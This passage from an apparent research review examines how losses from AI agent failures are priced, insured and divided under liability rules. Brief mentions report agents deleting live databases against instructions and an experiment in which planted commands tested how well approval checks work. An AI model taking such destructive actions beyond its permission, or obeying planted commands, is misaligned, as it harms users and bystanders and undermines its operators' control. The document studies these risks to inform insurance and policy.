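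Comparing losses with and without a check is more direct. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But users chose their type of approval, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. A firm could remove this problem by assigning the type of check at random on tasks where mistakes are easy to undo.

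Such a trial would have to count bystanders' losses as well as the firm's own. Otherwise, a precaution that mainly prevents losses to bystanders, like the separate copy of the database in the dental example, could look wasteful.

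## Insurance claims and loss models

An insurance claim is usually better evidence of a loss than a survey answer, because the insurer checks it before paying. It also shows part of how the loss was divided, since the insurer knows how much it paid and how much it left the customer to cover. But there is no public history of claims for AI agents, so researchers have modelled what insurers would have to pay and used evidence from older risks such as car crashes and software outages.

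### From a log to a probability

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed method for pricing agent failures from traces, one task at a time for a particular customer. The same model may be harmless in a test environment and cause very expensive failures in a bank's payment system, so a single price for everyone who uses the model would be wrong for most of them.

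Software first sorts the actions in the trace into classes such as reading, writing, sending a message, paying and deleting. It then gives each action five scores:

- *Irreversibility* (α) is 0 for reading a file, 0.1 for changing a file whose earlier versions are saved, 0.9 for a completed payment and 1 for a permanent deletion.
- *Blast radius* (β) reflects how many files, records, services or outside parties the action affects.
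- *Uncertainty* (γ) is higher if the agent might have acted differently on another attempt.
- *Timing* (δ) reflects where in the task the action comes.
- *Attribution* (ε) reflects how clearly the log would show that the agent caused a loss.

The score for an action is:

r = α × (w₁σ(β) + w₂γ + w₃δ + w₄ε)

The weights w₁ to w₄ add to 1 and depend on the type of work, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. α is zero for reading a file and multiplies everything else, so reading always scores zero, however many files the agent reads.

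The score for the whole trace, R, is 60% of the average action score plus 40% of the average for the worst fifth of actions. The extra weight on the worst actions means that one dangerous action noticeably affects R even among a hundred harmless ones. The probability of a loss is p = σ(6R − 3), where 6 and −3 are default values that an insurer would adjust for each type of work.

In one example, a coding agent repairs software that reads dates and then alters a live database. The repair scores 0.081, the database change scores 0.621, and the agent's other eight actions score zero. Xu and colleagues calculate an R of 0.29 and a p of 22%, but they seem to have used only the single worst action for the second part of R. Averaging the worst fifth, which is two of the ten actions, gives an R of 0.18 and a p of 13%. A small scoring choice can therefore change the estimated risk by about 40%.

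### From a probability to a claim

The next step converts the probability into the amount that the insurer expects to pay:

L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

- *L* is the expected claimable loss.
- *p* is the probability of a loss that leads to a claim.
- *v* is a discount for weak evidence, equal to the average attribution score of the actions in the trace.
- *ρ* is the share of each claim that the customer agrees to pay.
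- *S* is the size of the loss if one happens.
- *D* is the deductible, the first part of any loss, which the customer pays.
- *C* is the limit, the most that the policy covers.
- *E* means the average over all the possible sizes of loss.

Suppose a task has a 2% chance of causing a $60,000 loss. The policy has a $10,000 deductible and a $40,000 limit, the customer pays 10% of each claim, and v, the discount factor for weak evidence, is 0.8. Subtracting the deductible leaves $50,000, which the limit cuts to $40,000. The customer's 10% share reduces this to $36,000, and multiplying by v reduces it to $28,800. The insurer's expected payment, L, is 2% of that, or $576. This is less than half of the expected total loss, which is 2% of $60,000, or $1,200.

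| Part of the expected loss | Amount |
|---|---|
| Deductible | $200 |
| Loss above the limit | $200 |
| Customer's 10% share | $80 |
| Discount for weak evidence | $144 |
| Insurer's payment | $576 |
| Total | $1,200 |

If the agent damaged the policyholder's own data, the policyholder bears the other $624. If the agent damaged someone else's data, the policyholder bears the $624 only if legally liable and able to pay. Otherwise the victim bears some or all of it.

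The calculation leaves out some losses to bystanders. Xu and colleagues base the size of a loss, S, mainly on the value of the customer's own assets and on how much of its live business the agent can reach. In the opening dental example, S would not include a patient's wasted morning, so the $1,200 could be well below the total loss to society.

The policyholder also pays the premium. Xu and colleagues add a margin for very large losses, and in the database example the premium is $12,324 against an expected loss of $6,453. In a cost account, premiums and claims payments are transfers, but the insurer's administrative costs are real costs. A premium that large for one small repair suggests that having an engineer check the database change first would be much cheaper.

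### When a review is worth paying for

Under one proposed rule, a person should review an action if the review would reduce expected claims by more than it costs. The assumed cost of a review is $80 for coding work and $220 for financial work.

In the $60,000 example, a review that prevented a fifth of the losses would save the insurer about $115, more than its $80 cost. A review that prevented only a tenth would save the insurer $58, so an insurer following the rule would reject it. But that review would still be worthwhile for the insurer and policyholder together, because a tenth of the total expected loss is $120. The rule therefore leads to too little checking whenever part of the loss falls outside the policy.

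### How far to trust the results

In a simulation of 25,000 tasks, Xu and colleagues reduced the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569 by basing prices on traces instead of charging one price for the whole product. With a single price, customers doing low-risk work overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial firms underpaid by up to $55,000. Low-risk customers would presumably leave, and the price would have to rise for those who remained.

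The error was small largely because the simulation generated the trace scores from each task's hidden probability of failure, then tested whether the scores could recover that probability. Real traces were much less informative. On 5,000 traces from coding agents, the method gave a failed task a higher risk score than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers also had an expert check the labels on 300 real traces. The expert accepted 295 unchanged, but the labels were already filled in, which makes agreement more likely. The expert gave the reasoning behind the loss a full "yes" in only 53.7% of cases and a partial one in the rest. The review suggests that the labels are reasonable, but it is not evidence that the dollar amounts are right.

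On 1,000 of the real coding traces, selecting tasks for review by expected loss led to reviews of 19% of tasks and cut the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%, to about $3,100. A simpler rule that stopped every deletion, database action and payment intervened in 26% of tasks and left that average at about $5,000. The agents' actions were real, but the customers, the losses and the effect of the reviews were assumed. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands suggests that real reviewers could prevent far less than was assumed.

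The dollar amounts are the weakest part of the simulation. It assumes an average loss of $501,000 for a failure in financial work, $24,300 in coding and $4,100 in document work. Xu and colleagues checked the general scale against 31 public cases, but most were data breaches, cyberattacks and ordinary software failures. They present the results as a way to compare policies, not as insurance rates. The finding that selective review can do better than banning certain tools is more believable than any of the amounts.

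The method also works only for agents with a fixed type of task and limited permissions, because an insurer needs comparable past traces. Xu and colleagues exclude agents that set new goals for themselves or explore without a defined task, whose losses may well be the hardest to bound.

### Reconstructing a loss after it happens

A claim requires proof of what the agent did, which can be hard to obtain even when everybody agrees that data is missing. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim*, propose a method called CER for judging whether a policyholder could make a successful claim. The letters stand for control, evidence and response, and each gets a score from 0 to 3:

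- *Control*: did technical limits prevent the agent from doing what it was not allowed to do?
- *Evidence*: can an outsider use the surviving records to work out what the agent did and how this caused the loss?
- *Response*: does the policyholder have insurance that covers this kind of loss?

Leung and colleagues consider a risk properly transferred to an insurer only if the loss scores at least 2 on all three measures. They keep the scores separate because a strong record of events doesn't help an uninsured firm, and an insured firm may need records to benefit from its insurance.

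The evidence for a claim should cover the agent's instructions and inputs, the model version, the tools and passwords the agent could use, any human approvals, its actions, and the calculation of the loss. It doesn't need to include an exact replay of the agent's run. A firm that uses someone else's model may not hold all these records, so its contract needs to require the supplier to keep them and hand them over.

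Leung and colleagues gave the PocketOS and Replit deletions the same scores: 0 for control, 2 for evidence and 1 for response. Instructions to leave live data alone earned no credit for control, because the agents could still delete it. The 1 for response means an ordinary cyber or professional policy might have paid, depending on its wording. They scored the cases from public reports, without seeing any insurance policies, and have not tested the method on actual claims.

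A claim could still succeed with a control score of 0. Leung and colleagues acknowledge that insurance often pays for careless human conduct without requiring technical controls. They want stricter treatment for agents because an agent can do far more damage than a person in a few seconds and is not deterred by the threat of dismissal.

CER and trace-based pricing treat uncertain evidence differently. If the records leave an even chance that the agent caused a $20,000 loss, a v of 0.5 in Xu and colleagues' formula would halve the expected claim. Under CER, the same records might score 1 for evidence, and the policyholder would have to assume it bears the whole loss. Halving suits an insurer pricing thousands of tasks, but a small firm that depends on one claim has good reason to use the stricter CER test.

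The evidence can also change who finally pays. An insurer that has paid a claim may be able to recover the money from a supplier that caused the loss, which is called subrogation. This depends on the supplier's contract and on whether the supplier will release its records. A bystander usually has neither the records nor a contract that gives access to them.

If a test relies on a firm's own records, the firm has a reason to keep only the favourable ones. Leung and colleagues suggest independent audits to reduce this problem. Automatically copying the records to a third party would probably help too, but it would add to the cost of protection.

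### Real claims from driverless cars

Driverless cars are among the few AI systems with published claims data. Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) compares claims against its driverless taxis with claims against human drivers in the same regions. Waymo's partner in the study was Swiss Re, which insures other insurance companies. The study counts third-party liability claims, which people make when they hold a car's driver or operator responsible for damage or injury, so it mainly measures harm to outsiders, which surveys of companies tend to miss.

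The data cover 25.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, still uses this comparison as the main claims evidence and gives the following results:

| Type of claim | Waymo claims | Per million miles | Reduction against all human drivers | Reduction against drivers of the newest cars |
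|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 0.36 | 88% | 86% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 0.08 | 92% | 90% |

At human drivers' rate, the same distance would have produced 70 to 80 property claims and about 25 injury claims. The difference is too large to be luck, but its size is uncertain because Waymo had so few claims. Its two injury claims are consistent with a long-run average of 0.2 to 7 over that distance, so the true reduction in injury claims could be anywhere from about 70% to 99%.

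The comparison also depends on how far the human drivers drove. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), discussing an earlier and smaller version of the study, points out that the mileage of insured drivers was an estimate. The earlier version found 0.78 property claims per million miles for Waymo and 3.26 for human drivers. If the human drivers had driven 20% further than estimated, their rate would fall to about 2.7, still more than three times Waymo's.

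Larger and newer studies count crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. This 68% reduction is consistent with the 88% reduction in property claims, because other drivers cause some of Waymo's crashes, and those are less likely to produce a claim against Waymo.

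Insurers need to know the size of claims as well as their number, because a car that crashed a third as often but cost three times as much to repair each time would be no cheaper to insure. According to *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026), NAMIC, a trade association of US insurers, wants credible data on how often claims occur, how large they are, what causes them and what repairs cost.

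Even millions of miles may not be enough to set a price for one city. Insurers usually combine a customer's own record with the average for a wider group, giving the customer's record a weight of:

Z = w / (w + K)

Here w is the amount of experience, such as miles driven, and K is larger when chance matters more than real differences between customers. Suppose Z is 0.3, a city's own rate is two claims per million miles and the wider average is four. The combined estimate is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.4 claims per million miles. Jang used 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles and found weights of 0.12 to 0.46 for the four cities' own records, so the wider average counted for more than half of every city's estimate.

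Each new version of the driving software may also change the risk, which makes data from older miles less useful for estimating it. Software agents have the same problem and lack a good equivalent of a mile, because one task may be a search for a restaurant while another moves a company's payroll. Many bystanders harmed by a software agent, unlike people hit by a driverless taxi, don't know whose it was, so claims could be rare even if losses to bystanders were common.

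### Why more customers may not reduce the risk

Insurance works well when losses are independent. If one house burns down, premiums from thousands of other homeowners usually cover the loss. Agents that share a model may fail together, and then many customers would make claims at once.

Suppose each customer has a 2% chance a year of a $50,000 loss, so the average loss is $1,000. The table shows how far the insurer's average cost per customer typically varies from that $1,000 (its standard deviation), depending on whether customers fail separately or all together:

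| Number of customers | Separate failures | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $700 | $7,000 |
| 10,000 | $70 | $7,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $7 | $7,000 |

An insurer with a million customers can predict its costs almost exactly if failures are separate, but if the risk is a shared failure, it pays nothing in 49 years out of 50 and $50bn in the other. Adding customers brings in more premiums but raises the cost of the bad year in the same proportion.

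Xu and colleagues prove this for a mixture of ordinary years and bad ones. If a shared failure has probability q, and the average claim is μ₀ in an ordinary year and μ₁ in a bad one, the variance of the average claim approaches q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)² as the number of customers grows. This limit is zero only if a shared failure is impossible, is certain, or costs the same on average as an ordinary year. With q = 0.02, μ₀ = $0 and μ₁ = $50,000, the square root of the limit is the $7,000 in the table.

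How close agents come to the right-hand column is uncertain. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply about 80% of the market for the underlying models. Three cloud companies provide roughly 60% of the computing services that agents run on. A bug in one popular application can also reach all its customers. But each developer offers several models that fail in different ways, and most companies that build applications keep a second developer's model ready as a backup. A backup helps if a model goes offline, but it helps less if the model keeps running and gives plausible wrong answers, because nobody sees a reason to switch.

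Trout and colleagues also count a change in the law as a shared risk. A single court ruling could make thousands of operators liable for losses that others used to bear. Their insurers would then see claims rise all at once, even though agents had done no more damage than before.

Insurers can respond to shared failures by holding more money in reserve, buying reinsurance, lowering coverage limits or excluding those failures. Pricing individual tasks more accurately is not enough. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, premiums with a moderate margin for very large losses covered a year's claims and administrative costs in only 24% of cases. A much larger margin raised this to 80%, but fewer customers bought the insurance.

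### Two large losses and who bore them

Nobody has published a detailed breakdown of who bears a large loss from a shared agent failure. Two events outside AI give some idea of how such a loss might be divided.

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers. No attacker was involved, so the event resembles a flawed update to a widely used AI model. Parametrix, a company that models and insures technology outages, estimated a direct loss of $5.4bn for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. It expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of this, because large companies had high deductibles and low policy limits compared with their losses. The companies would bear the remaining $4.3bn to $4.9bn unless they could recover some of it from CrowdStrike.

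The estimate excludes smaller firms and the companies' customers. The airline Delta cancelled thousands of flights and put its loss at $500m, a figure that Xu and colleagues list as disputed. Delta told investors that about $380m of this was lost revenue, mainly from refunds and compensation to passengers. Delta's figure therefore includes these transfers but not the hours passengers lost without compensation.

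The 2025 cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) was a crime, but it shows how a loss can spread through suppliers. JLR stopped production for weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British nonprofit that assesses large cyber events for insurers and others, estimated that the attack cost the British economy £1.9bn and affected more than 5,000 organisations. It estimated that JLR bore more than half of the cost, and its suppliers, dealers and local businesses bore the rest.

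Insurers probably paid for little of this. The trade press reported that JLR had no cyber insurance at the time. A supplier's own policy might not cover its losses either, because the supplier's computers were working normally and it had only lost orders. The British government offered to guarantee a £1.5bn loan to JLR, which moved some of the financial risk to taxpayers but was not itself a £1.5bn loss.

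Estimates like this depend heavily on how long the disruption lasts and how much work firms catch up on later. If a supplier loses £100,000 of orders in September but gets £70,000 of them back in November, its lasting loss is at most £30,000, and less if it saved on materials. But a small supplier could run out of cash in October, so a delay that looks harmless in the yearly total may do permanent damage.

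The same division matters for agents. If a scheduling agent failed and stopped work at a large factory, the operator's insurer might record a claim from the factory and nothing from its suppliers. A model of the whole loss would also need to include the suppliers' lost orders, without counting the same goods twice, once as the factory's lost sales and again further down the supply chain.

### What insurers cover and exclude in 2026

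Most insurance cover for agent failures is currently unintentional. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents came from "silent" coverage, meaning policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude AI. The lead writer works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in selling dedicated AI cover, but staff of established insurers such as QBE and Generali also contributed to the report.

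Losses that insurers pay under silent coverage are also hard to identify. A firm might claim for a deleted database under its cyber policy, and the insurer might record a data loss without noting that an agent caused it. Insurers could cheaply start building the missing history by adding one question about agents to the claims form. Estimating how losses are divided would also require them to record the full loss before the deductible and who suffered it.

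Some insurers have begun to exclude AI explicitly. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation that arise from generative AI. Today's agents run on generative models, so these exclusions could well apply to harm they cause. The exclusions probably matter less for deleted databases, because the standard US general liability wording already excludes electronic data from tangible property.

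Other insurers have introduced cover specifically for AI. In February 2026, Mosaic and Munich Re announced cover for companies that sell AI, and Chaucer and Armilla announced a combined insurance structure called Vanguard AI (both cited in Leung and colleagues). Coalition's deepfake cover, introduced in December 2025, deals mainly with crime and so has little bearing on agent failures.

No general rule says which agent losses a firm can claim for, since this depends on the wording of its policy. The likely position for the main types of loss is as follows:

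| Loss | Insurance that might pay | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes its user's data | Cyber or data restoration | Many policies require separate backups |
| A client sues over an agent's mistake | Professional or technology liability | AI exclusions, or weak evidence of the cause |
| An agent causes injury or physical damage | General liability | The new generative AI exclusions |
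| An outsider tricks an agent into leaking data | Cyber | Conditions about security controls |
| A shared model fails for many firms at once | Cyber or specialist AI cover | Low limits or an exclusion for suppliers' failures |
| Strangers each lose an hour | Liability cover of the user or operator | Few would claim, and the insured firm may not be liable |

The row on shared failures could become more important. Trout and colleagues recommend that, for now, insurers exclude losses they can't safely cover, including those from failures at the companies supplying the models. This would protect insurers from every customer claiming in the same year, but it would also leave the largest agent losses with the operators, users and bystanders who first suffer them, unless the developer or the government paid.

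## Economic models of who should bear the loss

Before insurance can spread a loss, somebody must be responsible for it, and economists have long studied who that should be. They usually look for the rule that minimises the combined cost of accidents and prevention, allowing for the benefits of the activity that causes the accidents. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, uses this standard and explicitly sets aside fairness, court costs and people's dislike of risk. When a model excludes fairness, the best rule under it can be one that leaves a loss with a blameless victim.

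### Bargaining, and what to do when it fails

*The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) argues that harm is reciprocal, because stopping one party from harming another harms the first. In its example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land, and adding a third steer would destroy another $3 of crops. If the rancher is liable for the damage, keeping the third steer costs him $3. If he isn't liable, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to keep only two, so he gives up that $3 by keeping the third. The herd in the example is therefore the same size under either rule, and the law affects only which of the two is richer.

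This result assumes that bargaining costs nothing. Developers and operators already have contracts with each other, so they may come close to meeting that assumption. But a dental practice's patients can't negotiate with the operator of a coding agent they have never heard of.

Coase's argument also means that the party harmed is sometimes the one that should change. The farmer in his example might do better to leave a strip of land unplanted. Similarly, the owner of a dormant wiki could perhaps have closed it to public edits for less than it would cost to make every agent behave well there.

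Guido Calabresi argued that when bargaining fails, the loss should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent it at the lowest cost. In 1972 Calabresi and Hirschoff proposed a liability test based on this idea as an alternative to the Learned Hand test, under which a party is at fault if it skipped a precaution that cost less than the expected loss it would have prevented. For a flaw in a shared model, the cheapest avoider is probably the developer, since one fix protects every operator. It is more likely the operator or the user if the agent had needless access to live data. The test is hard to apply because a court has to identify this party, and often two parties could each prevent part of the loss.

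*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) distinguishes two ways to protect a potential victim. Under a liability rule, others may cause the harm if they pay for it afterwards. Under a property rule, they need the victim's consent first. Wikipedia's requirement that bots get approval works like a property rule. A property rule helps a bystander who can refuse in advance, but is little help to one who doesn't know the agent exists.

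### One operator's decision

Under *strict liability*, a party pays for the losses it causes, however careful it was. Under *negligence*, it pays only if it took less than *due care*, the level of care the law requires.

Suppose precautions cost an operator $30,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of a failure from 10% to 4%. A failure costs users $200,000 and bystanders $600,000. The precautions therefore prevent an average of $48,000 in losses a year (6% of $800,000), for a net gain to society of $18,000. But an operator that has to compensate only its users saves $12,000 a year (6% of $200,000), less than the precautions cost, so it doesn't take them.

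Making the operator liable to everyone it harms corrects this, if it can pay. If it can pay no more than $300,000, taking care saves it only $18,000, so it again takes none. The table shows the average yearly cost to each party, assuming users and bystanders share a limited payment in proportion to their losses.

| Rule | Does the operator take care? | Operator | Users | Bystanders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
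| Operator pays users only | No | $20,000 | $0 | $60,000 | $80,000 |
| Negligence | Yes | $30,000 | $8,000 | $24,000 | $62,000 |
| Strict liability | Yes | $62,000 | $0 | $0 | $62,000 |
| Strict liability, operator can pay $300,000 | No | $30,000 | $12,500 | $37,500 | $80,000 |

Negligence and strict liability produce the same care and the same total, but under negligence users and bystanders bear $32,000 a year in losses, because a careful operator owes them nothing. These uncompensated losses could be large for AI agents. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a policy report on harms from AI agents, Haykel (2025) warns that agents may cause harm even when nobody has been grossly negligent.

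The operator may pass its $62,000 on to its users. In Shavell's model of competing taxi firms, strict liability raises fares by the expected harm to pedestrians. If the operator has 1,000 users and many competitors, each user would probably pay about $62 more a year. This is desirable in the model because users then see the full cost of the service before deciding how much to buy.

### How much work agents should do

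Harm depends on how much people do an activity as well as how carefully they do it. A careful driver who drives twice as far will hit about twice as many pedestrians. Shavell argues that careful drivers drive too much under a negligence rule because they don't pay for the accidents that still happen.

Suppose the agent is worth $50,000 a year to its operator and users combined, before the cost of care and failures. Care costs them $30,000 and the remaining failures cost them an average of $8,000, so they gain $12,000. Bystanders lose $24,000, which makes society $12,000 worse off than if nobody ran the agent. The operator would still run it under negligence, but under strict liability the operator would lose money and stop.

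US courts mostly reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell (2018) rejects the requirement that the activity be uncommon. His objection matters for AI agents, which may soon be too common to qualify for strict liability, even though a common activity does more total harm than a rare one with the same risk.

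Strict liability gives even a careful operator a reason to hide its involvement, because the operator still expects to pay for harm ($32,000 a year in the example). *Precaution v. avoidance* finds that negligence is the better rule when injurers can spend money on avoiding liability as well as on care. An operator might avoid liability by keeping poor traces or letting its agents visit websites without identifying themselves. If users always claim but bystanders can't always find out whose agent harmed them, care pays for itself only if bystanders identify the operator at least half of the time.

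### Operators that cannot pay

Lawyers call a party "judgment proof" if it can't pay what a court orders. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that such a party takes too little care and may also take on too much risky activity, because it treats any loss larger than its assets as equal to them. The operator in the example needs at least $500,000 in assets before strict liability makes care worthwhile.

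The problem is milder under negligence, because due care removes the whole liability instead of only making it less likely. An operator with $400,000 would expect to pay $40,000 a year in liability if it took no care and nothing if it did, so it would spend the $30,000 on care. Under strict liability, care would save the same operator only $24,000.

An operator with few assets also has little reason to insure. If an operator with $300,000 bought full cover for an $800,000 loss, five eighths of the premium would pay for losses that it could otherwise leave with its victims. Compulsory insurance could correct this if the insurer can check how much care the operator takes. A fair premium would then fall from $80,000 to $32,000 for a careful operator, and the $48,000 saved is more than the care costs. Shavell warns that if the insurer can't check, insurance may reduce care further.

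Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2006) point out in *When will judgment proof injurers take too much precaution?* that these firms can also spend too much on care. Victims can't claim money that a firm has already spent on care, so the firm in effect gets part of that care for free. In the example, this slightly lowers the assets needed under strict liability, from $500,000 to $480,000.

Their other point, which is probably more important for agents, is that a firm that can't pay in full may prefer precautions that make an accident less likely over ones that make it less severe. An operator with $300,000 gains nothing from a backup that cuts an $800,000 loss to $400,000, since it would pay $300,000 either way.

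Haykel discusses no-fault compensation, which could pay bystanders even when the operator is bankrupt or unknown. If every operator paid the same levy, however, operators would have little incentive to take care. With 1,000 operators sharing all losses equally, the operator in the example would have to spend $30,000 on care to reduce its own levy by $48. To encourage care, the levy would have to depend on each operator's precautions or record.

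### What users know

Users can protect themselves by paying less for a careless operator's service, but bystanders can't, because they buy nothing from the operator. Each of the 1,000 users expects to lose $20 a year if the operator takes no care and $8 if it does. Users who know this would pay up to $12 more for a careful operator's service, so even an operator with no legal liability to them would lose $12,000 of revenue by not taking care.

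Shavell's results for firms that sell a product or service depend on what customers know:

| Who suffers the loss | No liability | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who know each seller's risk | Efficient | Efficient | Efficient |
| Customers who know only the average risk | Too little care | Efficient | Efficient |
| Customers who misjudge the average risk | Too little care, wrong amount bought | Wrong amount bought | Efficient |
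| Strangers | Too little care, too much sold | Too much sold | Efficient |

The second row may describe many users of agents. They may have read that agents sometimes delete files but not know which operator's agent does so least often. If so, a careful operator can't charge more than a careless one and has no reason to spend the $30,000. People in Anthropic's trading experiment rated deals by a weaker agent almost exactly as highly as deals by a stronger one, which suggests that users may find it hard to see such differences between agents.

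Strict liability looks best in every row, but this assumes that money can make up for the loss and that victims can do nothing to prevent it. In Shavell's example, the owner of a power lawn mower has no reason to mow less often if the manufacturer pays for every accident. Likewise, a user with a flat monthly subscription and guaranteed full compensation would have no reason to limit the number of risky tasks they give an AI agent.

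### When several parties can take care

Suppose the developer can also take care, at a cost of $10,000 a year for this operator's service, and that this cuts the chance of a failure by another two percentage points. That would prevent $16,000 of losses a year. Both precautions are worth buying, and together they reduce the chance of a failure from 10% to 2%. Whether the two companies buy them depends on how the law divides the $800,000:

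| Who pays for a failure | Operator's saving from $30,000 of care | Developer's saving from $10,000 of care | Who takes care? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays half | $24,000 | $8,000 | Neither |
| Operator pays all | $48,000 | $0 | Operator |
| Developer pays all | $0 | $16,000 | Developer |
| A careless party pays all, if the other was careful | $64,000 | $32,000 | Both |

An equal split gives each company only half of the benefit of its own care. If the two companies, users and bystanders each bore a quarter of the loss, the savings would fall to $12,000 and $4,000. Users and bystanders can also take care, for example by writing clearer instructions or keeping their own copy of a booking, but they too would get only part of the benefit.

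Bargaining can help where the parties have a contract. An operator that bears the whole loss would pay the developer up to $16,000 for care that costs $10,000. But such a contract may be hard to write if each company has many partners and can't check what they do.

The last row of the table works because negligence lets each party escape the loss by being careful. But negligence requires a court to know what each party should have done, and it can't control choices that courts don't examine, such as how many tasks to give an agent. An injurer and a victim would both make those choices well only if each bore the whole loss. Shavell proves that no liability rule based on the parties' care and the harm can achieve this. A negligence rule combined with a tax on the injurer's activity could achieve it.

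### Residual liability for robots

Even if both companies take care, the 2% chance of a failure still costs an average of $16,000 a year. *Robotic Torts* (Guerra, Parisi and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the manufacturer pay for such accidents, where neither the operator nor the victim was negligent, even if the robot had no defect. Operators and victims would pay for losses caused by their own negligence.

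The model has three parties: a manufacturer that does safety research, an operator with some control over the robot, and a third-party victim. Courts can judge how much care operators and victims take, but not whether the manufacturer did enough research. Making the manufacturer pay for the remaining accidents gives it a reason to keep researching until another dollar of research saves less than a dollar of losses. Safer robots then become cheaper to sell because their makers expect to pay less for accidents.

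Operators would still use the robots too much unless the manufacturer charged them for the risk. AI developers could do this fairly easily, since many already charge by use. If the agent in the example performs 100,000 tasks a year, a fee of 16 cents a task would cover the $16,000.

Setting the right fee for each task would be much harder, and a flat fee would have the same fault as a single insurance price for every customer. A developer that releases a model for anyone to run on their own machines can't charge by task. The proposal also excludes fully autonomous robots, and courts may struggle to decide what a careful operator should have done when an agent works alone for hours. In *Liability or No Liability?*, Parisi (2023) explores extending the idea to third parties other than manufacturers. For agents, these might include a company that hosts databases.

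### Liability for platforms

*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) models a platform that connects firms with users. Some firms are safe and others harmful, and the platform can't tell them apart without paying to screen them. For AI agents, the platform might be an agent marketplace or a developer that supplies many small operators. If the firms can pay for all the harm they do, the harmful ones stay away and platform liability is unnecessary. If they can't, making the platform liable gives it a reason to screen them or raise its price.

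Screening matters most when the harmful firms make more money than the safe ones, because a price that drove them out would drive out the safe ones first. Suppose each harm costs $100 and the firms can pay nothing:

- A safe firm gains $20 from each interaction and causes harm a tenth of the time.
- A harmful firm gains $30 and causes harm half of the time.

A harmful interaction costs society $20, the $50 of expected harm minus the firm's $30 gain. The platform charges $20 per interaction, the most a safe firm will pay. If the platform owes $80 for each harm, it expects to pay $40 per harmful interaction and loses $20 after collecting its $20 fee, which matches the loss to society. If it owes the full $100, it loses $30 and spends too much on screening. The best rule in this case therefore leaves a fifth of the harm with the victims, which is efficient but would seem unfair to many people.

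In this version of the model, users are bystanders because they can't refuse individual interactions. In another version, they are shoppers who can refuse to buy. Platform liability is unnecessary if these shoppers can see how well the platform screens and take all of the harm into account. If they ignore the harm, perhaps because it falls on others, the results for bystanders apply. In the care example, even perfectly informed users would consider only a quarter of the harm if they cared only about themselves. Commenting on the model, Rysman (2023) agrees that the bystander version applies to harm suffered by anyone, but is less sure about the shopper version, since prices there reflect the harm that shoppers expect.

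Hua and Spier's main model fixes the share of harmful firms, but an operator can choose how much to spend on testing its agent. *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?* (Zennyo, 2023) models sellers that choose their safety spending, and they spend less when the platform shares the liability. In that model, compulsory platform liability can help or hurt consumers. It is more likely to help when the platform faces competition, and the gains are larger when the platform screens sellers that can't pay. A developer that accepted liability for its operators' failures would probably also need to inspect their safeguards.

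Spier and Van Loo (2024) conclude that economics no longer justifies broadly shielding platforms from liability, partly because platforms can now monitor automatically. That is a good argument against complete immunity, but it doesn't determine how much of the loss platforms should bear.

Some models from 2026 deal with AI directly. Choi's model uses the ratio of outsiders' losses to the firm's own. This ratio would be 3 in the care example, but it varies greatly in practice. It was close to zero when Replit's agent deleted a database, and probably much higher in the PocketOS case. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* subtracts companies' fines from consumer harm, but a fine paid to the state may deter the company without compensating anyone it harmed. *Delegation Rights* considers the platforms that agents log in to. These platforms can sometimes block agents, so they are better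 placed than most bystanders to protect themselves.

### What a measurement study must supply

Besides a failure rate and an average loss, researchers applying these models need to know how much each precaution reduces failures, which requires comparing similar agents with and without it. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands made this comparison for two kinds of approval. Researchers also need to know each party's loss, the cost of each party's care, the operator's ability to pay, and how often victims can identify the operator.

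In the care example, the answer changes at these points if the other numbers stay the same:

| Quantity | In the example | Where the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the operator's care | $30,000 | Above $48,000, care is not worth buying |
| Reduction in the chance of failure | 6 percentage points | Below 3.75 points, care is not worth buying |
| Bystanders' loss | $600,000 | Below $300,000, care is not worth buying |
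| What the operator can pay | Enough for the whole loss | Below $500,000, strict liability no longer leads to care |
| Bystanders who can identify the operator and claim | All | Below half, strict liability no longer leads to care |

To choose between liability rules, researchers also need to know how much more users will pay for a safer agent, which would show whether they recognise the risk. They need to know how much users cut back on tasks when the price rises, because strict liability's main advantage over negligence is that it limits activity. When several parties can take precautions, researchers also need to know whether one party's precautions make another's unnecessary.

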